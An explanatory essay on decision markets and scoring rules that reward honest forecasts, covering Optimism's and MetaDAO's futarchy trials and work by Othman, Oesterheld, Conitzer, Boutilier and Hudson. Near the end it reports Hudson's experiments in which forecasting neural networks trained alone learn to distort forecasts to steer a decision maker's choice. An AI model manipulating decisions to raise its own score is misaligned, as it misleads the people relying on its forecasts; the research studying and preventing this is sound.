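The largest public comparison between a decision market and a committee took place in 2025 at Optimism, a blockchain network whose members vote on how to spend its funds. The grants were meant to increase the total value that people had deposited with projects on the Superchain, the group of blockchains connected to Optimism. Under the plan Optimism announced beforehand, forecasters would estimate how much each project's deposits would grow if it received a grant of 100,000 OP, the network's own token. The five projects with the highest forecasts would each receive that grant, and a committee called the Grants Council would separately choose five from the same list.

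Forecasters traded with free play tokens, and the best performers won real OP. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades on 22 projects. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the council had two picks in common. Over 84 days, the market's five picks gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's original top five.

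The difference came mainly from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also chose the worst performer among the projects either side selected. The two sides differed on three picks each, so one success can decide the comparison. *InfoFi Domain*, a report that draws on the market operator's own experiments, presents the same contest as a 219-fold improvement in efficiency, with a gain of $61.50 per OP for the market's picks and $0.28 for the council's. The ratio is that large mostly because the council's figure was close to zero.

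The prices were very poor forecasts. The five winning forecasts added up to about $239 million, but a council member who commented on the findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million but stayed at zero, apparently because people disagreed about which deposits would count. Optimism suggests several reasons for the inflated forecasts: forecasters had no money to lose, the market's starting value of 50 million play tokens may have served as an anchor, and projects had a reason to push up their own prices. The prizes may also have encouraged wild bets, since Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) gave 75% of the weight to percentage profit and 25% to the amount won.

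The contest used a deterministic rule that selected the top five projects instead of only the top one. Optimism could measure growth at every project, funded or not, but it could not check how much an unfunded project would have grown with the grant. It also did not explain in its findings how the markets on unfunded projects settled.

A more basic problem is that forecasters estimated each project's growth with a grant but not without one. A project that was going to grow by $40 million anyway would outrank one that a grant would lift from zero to $30 million. So even perfectly accurate forecasts would have sent money to projects that were already growing, and that may be what happened. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared funded and unfunded projects on either side of the cutoff, using daily figures from December 2024 to June 2025. Funded projects seemed to gain from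 their grants, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for each project's earlier trend.

That comparison has its own weakness, because most of the projects just below the cutoff, where it should be fairest, received the same grant anyway. Polynomial and Silo, ranked fifth and sixth, had almost identical forecasts of $41.2 million, but Silo got 100,000 OP from the Grants Council. So did three of the four projects ranked just below Silo.

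The council is also an uncertain benchmark. The same council member complained of having little more than a list of names to choose from and proposed a random selection of projects as a better comparison. Optimism's organisers replied that the council had been free to collect applications as it normally does.

### MetaDAO

MetaDAO has gone further than Optimism, because its markets use real money and their results are binding. It runs on the Solana blockchain and provides decision markets to other organisations that issue tokens. For each proposal, people trade the organisation's token in two markets. Trades in one stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other stand only if it fails. According to Alea Research, the result depends entirely on which outcome traders expect to give the higher token price. In the version that Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* discusses,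 the average price over the trading period had to be 3% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market for a proposal to pass.

This is a deterministic rule with a margin in favour of doing nothing. MetaDAO cancels the trades in the losing market, so it never scores the option not taken. Averaging over time makes last-second manipulation expensive, but it also gives weight to early prices, which traders set while news could still arrive. Hanson recommends measuring prices in a short, announced window, after extra payments to bring out any remaining information. The margin also limits what the market can decide. As Blockworks points out, traders have no reason to expect a new mascot to move a token's price, so the market can't usefully choose one.

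Use of MetaDAO has grown, though it started small. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* described it as well known on Solana but little adopted. At the time, the first decision market of Sanctum, a new client, had drawn over 200 trades in three hours. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, six projects launched token sales through MetaDAO in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each of the previous quarters. MetaDAO also introduced a market maker that sets aside part of each project's trading funds for decision markets, where traders would otherwise find few people to trade with.

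These figures show that organisations will bind themselves to such markets and that people will trade in them, but not that the decisions were good. When a proposal passes, nobody learns what the token would have been worth if the proposal had failed. A later rise in the token's price might come from the proposal, from the wider market for tokens, or from good news that had made traders favour the proposal.

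People also remain involved in decisions that the markets supposedly make alone. Blockworks reports that MetaDAO makes all decisions through futarchy, but that any three of six key holders can remove or cancel proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that these systems still need human reviewers. But if reviewers act on information that traders lack, a proposal's survival reveals some of that information, and the "pass" price will reflect it.

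This problem is worse in advisory markets. Velora Growth Committee and Futarchy.fi's *PIP-72* proposed a trial with $50,000 of trading funds and non-binding prices. Velora's voters could approve or reject each proposal for their own reasons, like the board that knew the state of its firm.

MetaDAO could start to measure the effects of its decisions by adopting Hanson's 5% rule and comparing the proposals it blocked at random with those it let through. It would block about five of every 100 proposals that won their markets. Because these token prices are so volatile, MetaDAO could detect only very large effects from five blocked proposals.

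## Paying for a recommendation with a share of the result

Most of the problems so far come from forecasts about rejected actions. Under the max rule nobody can check these forecasts, and a manager who chooses at random to check them must sometimes hire the worse developer. The manager can avoid both problems by asking the forecaster only whom to hire and how likely that person is to finish on time. If the manager always follows the recommendation, he can check her only forecast against the project's outcome. The payment then has to make her want to recommend the better developer.

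Othman and Sandholm found a payment that does this when there are two outcomes. If the forecaster gives the recommended developer a chance p of finishing on time, the manager pays her 1 − (1 − p)² if the project is on time and charges her p² if it is late. When she believes the true chance is q, she expects

q × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q) × p² = q² − (p − q)²

The penalty (p − q)² is zero when she reports p = q, which leaves her with q². She can raise q² only by recommending a developer with a better chance.

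In the earlier example, A had a 50% chance and B a 25% chance, and a forecaster paid by a symmetric score gained by getting B hired. Here she loses by it:

| Recommendation and forecast | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% (honest) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.16 |
| B, 25% (accurate, but the worse developer) | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
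| B, 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

This asymmetric rule is half the ordinary quadratic score, plus half a point for success and minus half a point for failure. The one-point difference between success and failure is just large enough to keep the forecaster from preferring a predictable failure. If the manager made the difference 0.8 instead, the forecaster would expect a score of 0.10 for recommending a developer who is certain to be late and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance of being on time, so she would recommend the developer who is certain to be late.

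### Which decision makers can use such a rule

Chen and colleagues extended the idea to any number of outcomes and to decision makers with many kinds of preferences. They call a payment formula a recommendation rule if the forecaster earns the most by recommending what the decision maker would choose with her knowledge. With at least two actions available, they prove, a recommendation rule exists if and only if some convex function ranks outcome distributions as the decision maker does. More exactly, whenever the decision maker strictly prefers one distribution to another, the function must give it a higher value. (The function must also have a supporting line or plane at every point.)

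If such a function exists, the decision maker can use it as G in Chen and Kash's recipe for decision rules. With two outcomes and G equal to the square of the chance of success, the recipe gives the asymmetric rule.

The condition is also necessary. The most a forecaster can expect to earn is always a convex function of the true probabilities, so if no convex function matches the decision maker's preferences, then for some pair of distributions the forecaster expects to earn at least as much from the one the decision maker considers worse.

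Some reasonable preferences don't meet this condition. A manager who can give a bonus to only one of two equally deserving employees might prefer tossing a coin to picking one. No payment formula can give a forecaster a strict reason to recommend the toss, because her expected payment from the toss can't exceed the larger of her payments from the two certain awards. A decision maker whose preferences meet the condition never needs a random recommendation, because a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it.

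Anyone who maximises expected utility meets the convexity condition, whatever their attitude to financial risk, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex.

If a strictly convex function represents the decision maker's preferences, the forecaster also has a strict incentive to report honestly on the recommended action's outcomes. With two outcomes, the square of the chance of success is such a function. Chen and colleagues left open whether decision makers without a strictly convex representation could get the same guarantee. That question matters for a business that wants the highest expected profit and has more than two possible profits.

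### Why the manager can pay only for the average

Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that, apart from extreme cases, a decision maker who maximises expected utility can strictly reward a forecaster for correctly reporting the recommended action's expected utility, but nothing else about its outcomes. Also paying her to be right about the variance or the chance of a particular outcome would give her a reason to recommend worse actions.

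To see why, take a manager who cares only about expected revenue. A's product will certainly earn $500,000, and B's is equally likely to earn nothing or $1 million, so the manager is indifferent between them. Suppose an honest forecaster expects to earn $1 more from recommending A. If B's chance of earning $1 million were slightly above 50%, the manager would want B, but the forecaster would still recommend A because she would expect to earn almost $1 more from it. An extra dollar for recommending B would cause the opposite mistake. The two recommendations must therefore have exactly the same expected payment.

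She can therefore misdescribe B's product without lowering her expected payment, as long as she gets the average right. Say she reports that it is equally likely to earn nothing, $500,000 or $1 million. That report is a mixture of two parts B's gamble and one part A's certainty. Someone who believed it would expect the usual payment for an average of $500,000. That payment is a weighted average of what she could expect from the same report if B's gamble were the truth and if A's certainty were the truth. Neither amount can be above the usual payment, because a false report never has a higher expected payment than an honest one. Since the two average out to the usual payment, neither can be below it either.

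As a small exception, the manager can fine the forecaster if an outcome she called impossible happens, since an honest forecaster never expects to pay such a fine.

The same reasoning fixes the shape of the payment. If she reports an average of $500,000, all distributions with that average must bring her the same expected payment. The payment for earning $500,000 therefore lies exactly halfway between the payments for earning nothing and earning $1 million. Extending this to other amounts puts all the payments for a given report on one straight line. With m for the reported expected utility and y for the utility the decision maker actually gets, every proper rule has the form

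payment = f(m) × y − g(m)

where f(m) is never negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret f(m) as a number of shares in the project and g(m) as their total price.

### Selling shares at rising prices

The simplest rule of this kind pays the forecaster a fixed share of the revenue, such as 1%. Because she earns more when the manager does, any positive share gives her a strict incentive to recommend the best action, but it gives her no incentive to say how much revenue she expects.

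The manager can learn this by selling shares at a rising price and watching where she stops. In one schedule of Oesterheld and Conitzer's, the first sliver of a share costs nothing and the price rises steadily, reaching m once she has bought m shares. The average price is m/2, so m shares cost m²/2 and the payment is

m × y − m²/2

If she expects utility μ, she expects to gain only on the slivers that cost less than μ, so she stops at m = μ. Her expected gain is then μ²/2.

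With two outcomes, y is 1 if the project is on time and 0 if it is late, and m is the reported chance p. The schedule pays p − p²/2 if the project is on time and −p²/2 if it is late. Doubling these payments gives Othman and Sandholm's rule, which pays 2p − p², or 1 − (1 − p)², for an on-time project and −p² for a late one.

For example, the manager might sell up to 2% of a project that could earn as much as $1 million. The price of each additional small share rises steadily from zero to what that share would be worth if the project earned $1 million. The forecaster knows of one action with expected revenue of $600,000 and another with expected revenue of $400,000.

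| What the forecaster does | Stake bought | Price paid | Expected worth of stake | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the better action and reports $600,000 | 1.2% | $3,600 | $7,200 | $3,600 |
| Recommends the better action and reports $900,000 | 1.8% | $8,100 | $10,800 | $2,700 |
| Recommends the worse action and reports $400,000 | 0.8% | $1,600 | $3,200 | $1,600 |

The forecaster can lose money. If she reports honestly, she pays $3,600 for a stake that is worthless when the project earns nothing. A flat fee of $10,000 would cover her largest possible loss, which occurs if she buys the full 2% and the project earns nothing.

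Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule amounts to a schedule like this, possibly with a free or compulsory stake at the start. The prices must never fall as she buys more. Otherwise she might buy everything or nothing, and the amount she buys would no longer show what she expects. The prices also can't depend on which action she recommends, because if shares in A's project were cheaper, she could prefer A just for the lower price.

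Within these limits, the manager can choose what to learn. If he only needs to know whether expected revenue is above $500,000, he can give the expert one small stake for free and offer to sell her a second at what it would be worth if expected revenue were exactly $500,000. She will buy the second stake only if she expects revenue to be higher than that.

The number of shares, f(μ), is also the slope at μ of the convex function G, where G(μ) is what an honest forecaster expects to earn from an action with expected utility μ. G is convex because the share price rises, and it never decreases because the forecaster can't hold a negative number of shares.

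The method still works if the manager will learn something relevant after hearing from the forecaster. For instance, a client may be about to choose between a simple product and a complex one. The forecaster recommends a developer for each case and buys shares for each case, which pay only if that case occurs. If she thinks the client has an 80% chance of choosing the simple product, and developer A has a 50% chance of finishing it on time, a share for that case is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to her. The manager can divide 0.4 by 0.8 to recover her 50% estimate for A. The manager can pay for the 80% forecast with an ordinary quadratic score, because hiring A or B won't change which product the client chooses.

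Paying with a share of the result gives the manager much less information than choosing at random with inverse-probability payments, which can draw out the full distribution of results for every action. The manager learns only the recommended action and its expected result, but never has to take an action that looks bad.

### Several forecasters

Chen and colleagues established their result for a single forecaster and called the case of several forecasters an open challenge. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider any procedure, including a questionnaire or a market, that meets two conditions. It must lead the manager to the best action when every forecaster is honest, and each forecaster must do best by being honest when the others are. They prove that such a procedure must pay each forecaster according to a proper decision scoring rule, so every forecaster must hold shares in the result.

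In one procedure that works, each forecaster reports her private evidence and what she would recommend for every combination of evidence the others might hold. The manager looks up each forecaster's recommendation for the evidence the others reported, takes a majority vote among these recommendations, and pays each forecaster in shares.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof assumes that, whatever the others report, a forecaster could still have any belief about any action. This assumption can be false. If one adviser sometimes knows for certain which action is best, and the manager then always follows that adviser, a second adviser can't affect the choice in those cases, so the manager can safely pay her by the quadratic score for a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that forecasters can usually rule out some absurd possibilities, but they consider the assumption a useful model.

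When a recommendation is paid for with a share of the project's result, nobody may profit from the project's failure. In an ordinary prediction market, traders who think the forecast is too high correct it by selling, and they gain if the project is late. In a decision market, these traders would want the manager to hire someone worse. A pessimist may therefore own fewer shares than an optimist, but may not hold a short position.

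This restriction helps explain why a market scoring rule fails even with Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule. In the earlier market, where only B's price was wrong, a trader who left A's price alone had no stake in a project run by A, because the shares she received and the shares she owed cancelled out. By raising B's price from 20% to 80%, she acquired 1.2 shares in a project run by B. Her stake depended on whom the manager hired, so she preferred the worse developer.

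The manager also can't pay forecasters according to how much they change the manager's opinion. Say the manager plans to hire A and gives A a 70% chance of success. One forecaster might confirm this, while another might find that A's chance is only 10% and B's is 70%. Both recommend someone with a 70% chance, so both expect 0.49 under the asymmetric rule, although only the second has improved the project's chance of success. But if the manager added a bonus for changing the decision, a forecaster who thought A had a 70% chance and B had 69% could earn it by understating A's chance.

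Even a forecaster with nothing useful to add expects to gain from taking part under such a rule. The only remedy Oesterheld and Conitzer see is to set each forecaster's number of shares beforehand, in proportion to what the manager would pay to learn what that forecaster knows. Someone whose knowledge is worthless to the manager would get none. But the manager then has to judge the value of each forecaster's knowledge before hearing it.

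### Getting more than the average

Boeken and colleagues appear to contradict this work, since they give a payment that makes the forecaster strictly honest about the recommended action's whole distribution. They begin with the utility score, which pays the forecaster the utility the decision maker actually gets. To this they add a strictly proper score for the forecast about the action taken, multiplied by a small number Δ:

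payment = utility + Δ × score

Both utility and score must lie between 0 and 1, which excludes the logarithmic score because it has no lower limit. The decision maker must also know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. A forecaster who recommends a worse action then loses more than Δ in utility and can gain at most Δ from a better score. Once she has chosen the best action, her description of it affects only her score, so she describes it honestly.

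Both results can be correct because they make different assumptions about what the forecaster might believe. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument depends on actions with equal or almost equal expected utilities, as when B's chance was slightly above 50%. Boeken and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a known gap. If the forecaster could hold any beliefs at all, no positive Δ would be small enough.

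An example shows how much depends on the gap. A's product is equally likely to earn any of ten amounts from $100,000 to $1 million. The average is $550,000, or 0.55 if $1 million counts as 1. B's product is certain to earn a fixed amount. The manager sets Δ at 0.09 and uses the quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| B's certain revenue | Expected payment for A | Expected payment for B | Forecaster recommends |
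|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | 0.55 + 0.09 × 0.55 = 0.60 | 0.45 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.54 | A, the better action |
| $540,000 | 0.55 + 0.09 × 0.55 = 0.60 | 0.54 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.63 | B, the worse action |

In the second row the gap is only 0.01, so the assumption fails and the forecaster prefers the predictable product. But she never gains by recommending an action more than Δ worse than the best one, because the score can't offset a larger difference. A manager who is unsure of the gap can therefore set Δ to the largest loss worth risking for a detailed forecast. To avoid handing over the entire revenue, the manager can multiply the whole payment by 1%, but this reduces the reward for detail by the same factor.

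Boeken and colleagues suggest that a gap is plausible for a single high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a risky operation or a marketing campaign. The manager would need to know that the campaign will be clearly better or clearly worse than doing nothing, without knowing which. A gap is less plausible for a long list of similar candidates.

The theorem also requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the choice of action. If a developer works less hard after reading a gloomy forecast, there may be no accurate forecast to reward.

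Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that no gap would be necessary for a forecaster who cared first about her shares and used accuracy only to break exact ties. Their impossibility result concerns payments that add up to a single number, where a bonus for accuracy outweighs any small enough difference in utility.

The manager can also get a more detailed forecast by keeping some preferences private. Let "on time" be worth 1, "never" 0, and "a month late" some value v that the manager seals in an envelope beforehand. The forecaster supplies a full table, and the manager uses v to choose an action and to calculate m and y. Suppose the true chances for the chosen developer are 40% on time, 40% a month late and 20% never, but the forecaster reports 50%, 20% and 30%. If v is 0.5, the true and reported chances both give an expected utility of 0.6, so the error costs her nothing. If v is 0.8, the true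 chances give 0.72 but the reported ones give 0.66, so she buys too few shares. Because she doesn't know v, she does best to get all three chances right. Sealing v beforehand prevents the manager from later picking a value that reduces the payment.

### Forecasters with interests of their own

A share in the result competes with anything else the forecaster wants from the decision. If a project is worth $1 million when it is on time and nothing when it is late, each percentage point added to the chance of finishing on time raises the expected value of a 1% share by $100. A forecaster with that share who would pay $500 to see her friend A hired will recommend A unless B is more than five percentage points more likely to finish on time. Doubling her share would reduce that threshold to two and a half points.

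Boutilier's compensation rules instead remove the forecaster's outside interest by paying her an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision taken. He proves that every payment that makes such a forecaster honest has this form.

Suppose, in his example of the mayor's ceremony, that a booking at the relative's banquet hall is worth $100 to the forecaster, and that the mayor uses the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 50%. The mayor pays $500 per point of the quadratic score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% expects $260 if she reports it honestly. If she reports 50%, she expects $250 from the score and gets the $100 booking, for a total of $350. She gains by reporting 50% whenever she believes the chance is between about 18% and 50%. If the mayor deducts $100 from her payment each time the ceremony is held in the hall, she expects a total of $250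 from reporting 50% and still expects $260 from reporting 40%.

The forecaster might then refuse to take part. At $100 a point, an honest forecast of a 60% chance of rain earns $52 on average before the deduction, so she would expect to pay the mayor $48. If she thinks the mayor will use the hall anyway, she can collect her $100 by staying silent. Boutilier's stronger condition for participation requires her total to be at least what she would get from her favourite decision. At $500 a point, her expected score is never below $250, which is enough. At $100 a point, it can fall to $50, so the mayor would have to add a flat fee of $50.

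The mayor can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, without announcing the threshold in advance. But the mayor must know how large that gain is. If the mayor deducts $100 and the hall is worth $110 to the forecaster, she still gains $10 by getting it chosen. At $500 a point, she would lie only if her belief were less than ten percentage points below the threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the hall and the park. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and suggests making the score penalise errors most heavily near the thresholds where a wrong decision does the most harm.

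The subtraction also works with shares, where the action affects the outcome, unlike in the rain example. If the manager deducts $500 whenever A is hired, only the friend's share affects her recommendation, so she recommends the better developer. The manager still has to find out about the friendship and estimate how much it is worth to her in dollars.

The forecaster may also need a larger share to make investigating worthwhile. If she already knows the facts, any share is enough. But if an investigation would cost her $2,000 and raise the project's expected value by $100,000, a 1% share would give her only $1,000 of that gain, so she won't investigate. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, consider a principal who never learns what information each expert could have obtained or at what cost. They look for the payment scheme that minimises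 the principal's worst-case regret, which is the largest possible shortfall from the best achievable result.

### Putting a number on success

All these payments depend on y, so the manager has to decide what counts as success, express it as a number and measure it afterwards. An ordinary scoring rule needs only a record of which outcome occurred.

Profit works as the measure of the result only for a manager who is indifferent to risk. Suppose one action earns $400,000 for certain and another is equally likely to earn nothing or $1 million. A small firm whose utility is the square root of its profit would choose the certain $400,000, because its utility would be about 632, compared with an average of 500 for the gamble. A forecaster with a share of the profit would recommend the gamble, because its average profit is $500,000. The firm would have to pay her a share of the square root of the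 profit instead.

Random measurement errors do no harm if they average out, because the payment is linear in y and the forecaster cares only about her average payment. An error that favours some actions over others is more serious. If the manager measures success by first-year revenue, and A would reach the market sooner by skipping security tests, the forecaster has a reason to recommend A even if the later repairs would cost more than the extra revenue. Under a quadratic score she would care only about how well she could predict measured revenue, but a share pays her to look for actions that raise it, whether or not they also raise what the manager values.

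Businesses can at least start from accounts and share prices to value a result. A city choosing between a park and a road would have to agree on how many dollars of traffic delay an acre of trees is worth, and then estimate both after the work is finished. If officials can say which of two forecasts they prefer but can't agree on such a number, they can't sell shares in the result, although they may still be able to make several forecasters compete on accuracy.

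## Scoring two or more forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules*, which Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, describes a method for managers who can rank forecasts but can't put a number on success. The manager asks two or more forecasters for full tables of conditional forecasts, takes one action, and scores everyone's forecast for that action with the same symmetric, strictly proper rule. Each forecaster then receives

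payment = own score − average score of the other forecasters

These payments always add up to zero. With two forecasters, the one with the lower score pays the other the difference between their scores. If both forecast accurately, a predictable action raises both scores by the same amount, so neither gains when the manager takes it.

The manager also needs a rule for choosing an action when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the manager judges each action only by its most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* calls this rule optimistic.

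### The old lie stops paying

In the earlier example, A has a 50% chance of finishing on time, B has a 25% chance, and a lone forecaster gained by reporting 20% for A. Now the manager asks both Mia and Tom, who know the true chances, and uses the quadratic score. In each row below, both report 25% for B.

| Mia's forecast for A | Tom's forecast for A | Manager hires | Mia expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
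| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

Mia can't stop the manager from hiring A by lowering her forecast for A, because the manager goes by Tom's 50%. If both report 20% for A, the manager hires B and each has an expected score of 0.625, but subtracting one score from the other leaves both with zero. Either could then do better by reporting 50% for A. The manager would hire A, and the forecaster who reported 50% would expect to gain 0.18 from the other. Mia doesn't gain by raising her forecast for B either. If she reports 60%, the manager hires B and she expects to pay Tom 0.245, because his forecast for B is accurate.

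The optimistic rule makes the correction profitable. If the manager went by the less favourable forecast instead, Tom's 50% for A would have no effect as long as Mia reported 20%. The manager would hire B, Tom would earn nothing for being right, and both forecasters could keep lying.

A trader in a decision market can still gain by influencing which action is chosen, because the forecast she replaces may be far more wrong about one action than about another. Oesterheld pointed out that Hudson's scheme avoids this because it has no opening forecast from a sponsor. Each forecaster competes only against others who, Hudson assumes, know as much as she does.

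### Why the manager ends up with the best action

Hudson's main theorem concerns equilibria, meaning sets of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report. In every equilibrium, the manager takes the action he would choose if he knew the true chances, and every forecaster accurately reports the full distribution of outcomes for that action. The theorem holds for two or more forecasters and any finite number of actions and outcomes.

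The proof starts from the fact that, whatever action the manager takes, no forecast for it has a higher expected score than the truth. Every forecaster can therefore guarantee herself an expected payment of at least zero by reporting honestly. Since the payments add up to zero, everyone expects exactly zero in equilibrium.

Now suppose some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The manager will then take an action because of a false forecast. Another forecaster could report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the manager goes by the more favourable forecast, and would expect to profit from the first forecaster's error. That can't happen in equilibrium.

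In the remaining case, someone makes the best action look worse than it is. Any other forecaster could then report it accurately. The manager would take it, since no other action looks better, and the forecaster who corrected the report would again expect a profit. So nobody misreports the best action in equilibrium.

Scoring forecasters against each other avoids the impossibility result for a lone forecaster. It also gives the manager a full distribution, whereas paying a forecaster a share of the result reveals only an average. The manager must rank distributions consistently, but the ranking need not be representable by a convex function, so the scheme also works for a manager who would rather toss a coin than choose between two deserving employees.

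Honest forecasters expect to earn nothing, however, so the manager would have to add a flat fee to attract people.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score works for every consistent ranking a manager might have, except for scores that add a term depending only on the other forecasters' reports. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when developers train AI systems. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric payments, such as shares in the result, or schemes that give the forecasters different jobs.

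### Averaging the forecasts

The optimistic rule may be hard to follow when forecasters disagree. If Mia gives A a 90% chance and Tom gives it 10%, the manager has to act as if Tom had said nothing. Many managers would rather average the two forecasts.

Hudson proves that averaging works with two forecasters if the manager's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two he prefers. Expected utility maximisers satisfy it. Suppose A has an 80% chance and B a 70% chance, but Mia reports 0% for A and 70% for B. Tom can report 80% for A and 0% for B. The averages are then 40% and 35%, so the manager hires A. Tom profits from Mia's error about A, and his lie about B doesn't reduce his pay because B isn't hired.

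With three forecasters, this can fail. Suppose all three report 0% for A and 70% for B. If one of them switches to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages become 33% for A and 47% for B, so the manager still hires B. No single forecaster can get A hired, so none can profit by exposing the lie. Two of them together could get A hired, and Hudson shows that the theorem holds for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate like this. The manager could also pick one forecaster at random and follow her table. Hudson proves that this works for any number of forecasters, and since they all agree about the best action in equilibrium, the random pick doesn't affect which action is taken.

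### Forecasts about the actions not taken

As with a lone forecaster under a quasi-strictly proper score, forecasters gain nothing by lying about the rejected actions, though they don't have to be accurate about them. Competition limits how inaccurate they can safely be. Suppose A has an 80% chance of success and B a 75% chance, and Mia reports 60% for B. Tom can get B hired by reporting 81% for B. His forecast is then wrong by 6 points and hers by 15, so he expects to gain about 0.04. Only forecasts for B between 70% and 80% are safe from being exploited this way.

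The limit is much looser for bad actions. If A has a 50% chance and B a 25% chance, Mia can safely report 0% for B under the quadratic score, because Tom would have to report more than 50% to get B hired, and his error would be larger than hers. Under the logarithmic score, her penalty for reporting 0% would be infinite if B were hired and finished on time, which rules out that particular lie.

To get honest forecasts about every action, a manager could take an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise take the action with the best forecast. If all the forecasters gave the same false forecast for an action, each would have a reason to correct it, because the correction would create a disagreement and the manager would test it. The only equilibrium is for everyone to forecast honestly about every action. The forecasters then agree, so the manager takes the best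 action.

But this depends on the forecasters agreeing exactly. If Mia gives a hopeless candidate a 5% chance and Tom says 5.1%, the manager may hire that candidate. With small errors in every forecast, the choice has nothing to do with what the manager wants. The optimistic and averaging rules are much less fragile, because they usually still pick an action that is nearly the best when the forecasts have small errors.

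### Random choice among acceptable actions

The manager can learn about more actions by choosing at random, and with competing forecasters he can exclude actions he would never accept. Suppose developers A, B and C have true chances of success of 80%, 75% and 5%. The manager hires the developer with the highest forecast 90% of the time, divides the remaining 10% among any others forecast to have at least a 50% chance, and never hires anyone below that. With a lone forecaster or a market, he would have to give C some chance of being hired.

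Here Mia and Tom have a strict incentive to be honest about both A and B. If both reported 40% for B to rule B out, Tom could report 75% instead. The manager would then hire B 10% of the time, and Tom would expect to gain 0.0245.

The theorem applies when the manager bases his decision on the most favourable forecasts and meets three further conditions. A more favourable forecast for an action must never exclude that action, a less favourable one must never exclude a different action, and changes to an excluded action's forecast must have no effect while it stays excluded. In every equilibrium, the manager then chooses each action with the same probability as he would if he knew the truth.

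He doesn't have to divide the scores by those probabilities, so payments under the quadratic score never exceed two points. But the incentive shrinks with the probability. At $500 a point, Tom's correction is worth about $12 if the manager hires B 10% of the time, but only 12 cents if it's 0.1% of the time.

### Searching through many actions

To avoid requesting a forecast for each of 1,000 candidates, Hudson proposes that the manager split them into two halves and ask, for each half, how the project would turn out if he searched only that half and kept splitting it in the same way. The manager keeps the better half and repeats the process until he finds the best candidate, which takes about ten comparisons. Early forecasts influence which questions he asks later, but forecasters have no reason to exploit this because they expect to score zero in every later round.

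The manager often needs only one comparison. He first asks a forecaster, scored with an ordinary scoring rule, to predict whom he will eventually hire. He then compares that candidate with all the other candidates as a group. In equilibrium, the prediction is correct and the comparison confirms it.

These methods save more time for the manager than for the forecasters, who still have to work out the winner within each group. But the methods let the manager define actions in detail. "Hire A" leaves open the salary and the deadline, and a forecaster could influence those choices through her forecast. Asking about more specific actions reduces that influence.

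### Experiments with neural networks

Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences considered the most favourable forecasts and chose an action at random, giving better-looking actions a higher probability.

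Hudson trained forecasting networks on the logarithmic score, and the training adjusted each forecast for both its accuracy and its effect on the choice. Some networks trained alone. Others competed against a frozen copy of themselves that made identical forecasts. A third group used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other.

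| Training | Accuracy for the action chosen | Accuracy across all actions | Decision maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Competing, either version | Rose | Kept rising | Kept rising, to a higher level |

The differences between training alone and either form of competition were statistically significant. Manipulation reinforced itself in the networks trained alone. The worse a network's forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action, and the weaker its incentive to improve the forecast.

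The result for the frozen copy follows almost directly from the algebra. A network can gain by steering the choice only if it scores better than its opponent on some action, and an identical copy scores the same on every action. So the experiment confirms that this training method removes the pressure to manipulate, but it provides little evidence about whether two forecasters searching for profitable reports would end up reporting honestly.

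In a second experiment, Hudson tried to remove manipulation that networks had already learned. Training a network to compete against an identical copy worked about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. Competition between two slightly different forecasts worked faster, removed more of the manipulation and gave the decision maker higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over ignoring the effect, but not over competition with an identical copy.

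Hudson's guess about what caused the faster improvement changed between versions of the paper. The earlier guess is that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The final one is that when two forecasts differ and the decision maker takes the action in question, the more accurate forecast gains, which lets training progress again.

The main findings held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, added more forecasters, trained the networks on historical data first, or let the decision maker choose only from actions with above-median expected utility.

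### Forecasters who know different things

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true chances. If some don't, a forecaster can again have an incentive to steer the decision. Suppose Mia knows that A has a 60% chance and B only 10%, but Tom believes and reports 50% and 55%. If Mia reports honestly, the manager hires A and she expects to gain 0.02. If she reports 50% for A, the manager hires B because of Tom's forecast, and she expects to gain 0.405. As in a decision market, she profits by steering the manager to the candidate for whom the other forecast is most wrong.

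Private information also brings back the selection problem of conditional prices. If the manager hires A, Mia can infer something about Tom's forecast, so her best report may differ from her earlier belief.

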